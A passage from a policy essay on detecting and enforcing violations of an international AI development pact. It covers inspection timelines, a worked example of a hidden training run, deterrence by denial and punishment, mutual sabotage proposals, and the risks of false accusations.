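A uranium particle on a workshop wall can reveal what happened there years earlier, even after the owners have removed the machines. But a training run leaves no lasting physical mark on the chips, and the owner can delete the files. Inspectors who arrive late would therefore need records from taps or from the chips themselves, which is a reason to set up the recording before there is any suspicion. A training run also releases nothing into the air that a station in a neighboring country could measure, so the success with CFC-11 has limited relevance to AI.

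Discovering a secret program late would be worse with AI because a trained model can be copied. In Iraq, inspectors could blow up buildings, destroy the magnets and take away the six grams of plutonium that Iraq had secretly made. The Iraqis kept their knowledge but would have had to build everything again. If inspectors seized a hidden data center after it had trained a model, copies of the model could already be in a dozen other places. The owners would need chips to run the copies, but far fewer than they needed for training.

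Civilian use helped violators in all four cases. Biopreparat is the closest parallel to a large AI data center, because the same staff did both lawful and unlawful work in the same buildings.

The biggest difference is speed. The IAEA inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on the type, so that it should notice any missing material before anyone could turn it into a bomb. A large hidden site could repeat a recent frontier run in about a month, and a smaller one could pass MIRI's limit in days. Even monthly inspections would be too slow, so monitors would have to watch declared sites continuously and find hidden chips before a run began. But if a hidden project needed a decade to build superintelligence, as AI Futures estimates, it would take about as long as Iraq's bomb, and monitors would have time to find it.

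In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that nuclear detection has improved in bursts after crises, such as the discovery of Iraq's program, while the technology that helps cheaters evade it advances steadily. In their model, detection starts at 50 on an arbitrary scale and evasion starts at 20. If evasion gained six points a year, it would catch up in five years unless detection had another burst of improvement first.

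Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting an incomplete system for AI early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly. About 25 years passed between the first comprehensive nuclear safeguards and the Additional Protocol. By comparison, if algorithmic efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given AI capability will fall a thousandfold in less than four years.

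## Acting on suspicion: proof, penalties and sabotage

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the UN Security Council made its first demands about four years later. Catching a violator deters others only if they expect a response. The probability p in the payoff model must therefore cover every step from the first suspicious sign to the penalty.

Suppose monitors have an 87 percent chance of noticing a hidden site in time. Other states then have to ask for an explanation, inspect the site, agree that it breaks the pact, choose a penalty and carry it out. If each of these five steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance that a penalty follows is

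0.87 × 0.9^5 = 0.51

which is too low to deter even a cheater who would gain 100 and lose 50.

### From a power reading to a decision

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a party with a concern notifies the accused government and the Executive Council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

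If the Council approves, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials may watch it and search anyone who leaves, a power that would have helped the inspectors who chased Iraq's trucks in 1991. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to airstrikes.

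Suppose that a steel plant starts drawing 130 MW more than its output can explain. Someone has switched on 100,000 hidden H100s there and begun a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which will take 29 days. The draft limits the time for two of the steps, and the other durations are assumptions:

| Step | Time | Ends on day | Share of the run complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts compare the load with images, steel sales and chip records | 10 days (assumed) | 10 | 34% |
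| The government explains | 5 days (draft's limit) | 15 | 51% |
| The Council approves an inspection | 3 days (assumed) | 18 | 62% |
| The government opens the site | 1 day (draft's limit) | 19 | 65% |
| Inspectors examine the machines and report | 4 days (assumed) | 23 | 79% |
| The Council finds a violation and chooses a response | 7 days (assumed) | 30 | 100% |

In this example, the model is finished a day before the decision, even though nobody delays on purpose. With 500,000 chips, the run would end before the analysts had decided that the power reading was suspicious.

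The parties could save time by making the owner switch off the power while the case is open. The draft already similarly requires chips in declared data centers to stay off if monitors cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing. If the steel plant had to shut down on day 10, the run would stop about a third of the way through. An innocent steelmaker would lose about two weeks' production, so the pact would need to compensate it. A violator could refuse, but the refusal would itself be evidence, and the parties would have it on day 10 instead of day 19.

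For a project that needs years to build something new, a month's procedure is fast enough.

### Where a case can stall

The government might answer, perhaps truthfully, that the plant has installed a new furnace. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so a search method that flags about a hundred innocent buildings, as in the earlier example, would use up five years of inspections. An accuser therefore has to narrow down the suspects before it asks for an inspection.

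The best evidence of a violation is sometimes secret. If an engineer at the plant has told a foreign intelligence service about the chips, showing the tip to the Council could expose the engineer. Intelligence agencies also commonly share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, so a government may be certain of a violation but unable to show others the evidence.

The draft makes this problem worse. It requires the pact's technical body to protect informants' identities, but also to give the United States and China everything it learns about compliance, unfiltered. If someone reported a secret Chinese project to that body, Chinese officials might be able to work out from the report who had written it.

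Plan A avoids the need to protect sources at declared research data centers by publishing the centers' activity logs as they come in. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that rival companies and governments would notice a dangerous experiment almost immediately, whereas a company audited once a month could do what it liked between visits. The logs would not cover undeclared sites.

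Even when the facts are clear, the parties may disagree about who was responsible. The government could say that the steel company bought the chips on its own. A violator could also split the work across borders, for example by having a company in one country employ an engineer in a second who operates chips in a third. Scher and colleagues would make each state responsible for stopping whatever part happens on its territory. The accuser could then ask the government to shut the site and hand over the chips, and would not have to prove what the government knew. A government that had nothing to do with the project would lose little by agreeing.

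That works for a site with an address, but not for missing chips. Kokotajlo points out that, because of smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. Beijing could then want a deal, be honest about its intentions and still be unable to convince Washington. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them, because for a pact it matters more that China can find its chips than that the United States can.

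The most serious obstacle is that the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

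A blocked accuser could still take protective actions, which the draft allows any party with "credible evidence" of work toward superintelligence. The Council reviews these actions only afterwards, so China could veto a visit to the steel plant but not an airstrike on it. A party that is refused a visit therefore has a reason to take drastic action instead, which is probably the opposite of what the drafters wanted.

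### Punishment and denial

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes two ways to deter someone. Deterrence by denial persuades the other side that the forbidden act will fail. Deterrence by punishment persuades it that the act will leave it worse off even if it succeeds. Denial tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate, but only if it almost guarantees failure. The responses open to the parties fall on both sides of this line:

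| Response | Type | Effect on a hidden project | Cost to the states that respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending chip supplies or shared benefits | Mostly punishment | None on the chips it has, but it gets no replacements | Lost sales |
| Sanctions | Punishment | Little in the first months | Lost trade |
| Resuming their own AI development | Denial | Its lead shrinks or disappears | The race starts again |
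| Cyber sabotage | Denial | Delay | Retaliation in kind |
| Physical attack | Denial | The site is gone, but copies of the model may survive | Deaths, possibly war |

Suspending supplies is quick, and it is easy to reverse. Sanctions are slower, and their record against determined governments is poor. The Security Council imposed them on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but North Korea kept its nuclear program.

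A threat to resume development is the easiest to carry out because it needs no vote and no proof. If the parties signed because they thought superintelligence might kill everyone, it is also the threat they would least want to carry out, since building superintelligence themselves would create the same danger.

The best-known case of cyber sabotage is Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges. According to MIRI, it probably reached only 11 percent of the machines it could have affected. AI developers would be harder to stop for long because they save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. An operator who notices an attack on the chips can also cut the power before it spreads. Bombing a data center would do more lasting damage, but only to the building and its chips.

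The stronger the response, the more proof it needs. If a response prevents harm B when the accused is guilty and causes harm C when it is innocent, it is worth carrying out only if the probability of guilt is above

C / (B + C)

Suppose that suspending chip deliveries prevents 10 units of harm if the suspect is guilty and causes 2 if the suspect is innocent. Suspension would then be justified at 17 percent certainty of guilt. If an airstrike would prevent 100 units of harm in the first case and cause 400 in the second, the attacker should be 80 percent sure. Most evidence will support a level of certainty between those two figures, so members of a pact that allows only severe penalties will do nothing in most cases.

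Scher and colleagues want states to try milder steps such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force, except in emergencies. A state that uses force would have to say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not seize territory or try to change the government. The other parties would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a state that never joined would presumably see the bombing of its data center as an act of war.

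### Plan A's hostages

AI Futures bases enforcement in Plan A on mutually assured compute destruction. The threat covers only data centers built after the deal, so if the deal fails, both sides return to roughly the computing power they had before it. The new chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Each side would also build its new data centers within the other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the rival moved to seize them, the owners would presumably destroy their own chips first, and no missile would have to land near Washington or Beijing.

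The codes would provide deterrence by denial against an open breach in the new data centers, since the violator would lose the machines it was using. They would not affect smuggled chips in a bunker. A violator using those chips would lose its lawful data centers as punishment, but the secret one would keep running.

Kokotajlo describes the destruction as a last resort that should bring heavy losses to whoever orders it, so that nobody threatens it over a tariff. Short of that, governments would argue and apply ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, export controls or exclusion from the next Olympics.

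A government's threat to destroy its rival's computers may not be credible, because the rival could retaliate. Forethought points out that fear of retaliation helps nuclear deterrence by keeping nuclear powers from striking each other. The AI pact, however, depends on governments being willing to destroy a rival's computers, and the same fear would stop them.

China would have a particular reason to hesitate before punishing an American breach. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Of the older chips that the threat does not cover, the United States has 80 percent and China has 8 percent. Punishing the breach would therefore take China from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. China would also have to destroy the robots and chip factories that could rebuild the data centers,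 and by then those robots and factories would make up most of the physical economy.

Suppose a government would lose 30 units of value if both sides' computers were destroyed, and 100 if the rival's project ended in disaster. It should destroy the computers only if it thinks disaster is more than 30 percent likely. If AI becomes twice as important to the economy, the loss from destroying them doubles to 60, and the threshold rises to 60 percent. If the violator has also copied out the weights, so that destroying the computers only halves the risk, doing so prevents an expected loss of at most 50. That would not justify losing 60, even if disaster were otherwise certain. The threat therefore becomes less credible as AI spreads, while the growing stock of compute makes a breach more dangerous.

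Kokotajlo accepts part of this. In one case discussed in the interview, a new American president lets companies go ahead after real progress in safety research. Other governments are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies, and the United States calls their bluff. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be much better than today's race because the world would have had years to examine the safety case. He thinks the bigger danger is that regulators approve something they have misjudged.

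Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centers without asking a human. This would remove doubt about whether leaders would carry out the threat, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic. The threat also gets more complicated with more than two powers. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centers and China could reach only the rest, the United States could not stop a European project without China's help.

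Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that none of this removes the need for trust, because the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. The steel plant example supports this objection, because a kill switch provides a way to punish a violation, but a case can stall long before anyone has to decide how to punish it.

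### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an alternative to a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. The threat is meant to deter governments from starting such projects.

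MAIM is attractive because, unlike the procedure for the steel plant, it doesn't need a Council, consensus or proof that would satisfy a third party. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that something like it may happen by default, and notes that states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology.

But each government would still have to know when to attack. Hendrycks has given fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs as an example of a red line. He expects that such a project would take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. MIRI answers that this is about the latest possible moment to react, and that developers will approach it gradually. AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research. It is hard to say how large that share would have to be before a rival ought to attack, and Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to choose the same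 figure independently.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can see chips and data centers but not better algorithms. DeepSeek's model of January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Spies could learn more, but a laboratory can't tell a spy who is checking its progress from one who is stealing its methods, so it will try to keep both out. A government that thinks its rival is about to attack also has a reason to attack first.

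Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations unless it can detect them, and it would need the inspections to do that. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that is closer to blackmail than to deterrence.

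Sabotage might also achieve too little. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue more slowly. The author had not yet seen even missile strikes stop AI development altogether in a game. A delay will hardly deter a government that believes the winner will dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks, missiles are the only remaining means of sabotage, and the arrangement becomes dangerously unstable.

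Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists similar weaknesses and asks whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend it as a mixture of the two. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival built an unbeatable lead, so superpowers will make threats anyway, and the task is to make those threats less dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* offers a similarly hopeful view that states could see more of each other's projects and become better able to sabotage them.

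That defense is persuasive about the motive for sabotage, but it doesn't supply the missing information. MAIM also depends on a kind of trust. A government gains nothing by giving up its own project unless it can believe that its rival is giving up too and that its own remaining, harmless data centers will be left alone. States usually provide that assurance through inspections, declarations and agreed limits, so MAIM would need most of what a treaty contains.

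MIRI proposed moving the red line to something easier to observe, such as chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Seven months later, a draft agreement by its researchers combined such limits with the right to use force.

### False accusations and the end of a pact

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over forbidden weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Inspectors had been working there until days before the invasion. Similar mistakes would be easy to make with AI. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which China stockpiles chips to prepare a national cloud computing service, but American analysts conclude that it is racing for superintelligence and set off a round of sabotage.

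A pact can also collapse without the use of force. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, the two countries never resolved the dispute, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

In one of the earlier examples based on Gan's payoffs, a country had to be about 92 percent sure that its rival was complying before complying was the better choice. If every unresolved accusation leaves a separate 3 percent chance that the rival is cheating, confidence falls to 94 percent after two accusations and 91 percent after three. The third accusation would end the pact, even if all three were false. Clearing an innocent party quickly and publicly is therefore almost as valuable as catching a guilty one.

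An article in War on the Rocks recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. This would not make the evidence clearer, but a government might be less tempted to ignore a minor breach or leave the agreement if it knew that its rival would lose a few months of chip deliveries as a result.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. After that, other states could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters admit that this is hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb. A government that expelled the inspectors on the first day and kept 100,000 H100s running could complete a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP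 before the notice period ended, unless somebody stopped it by force.
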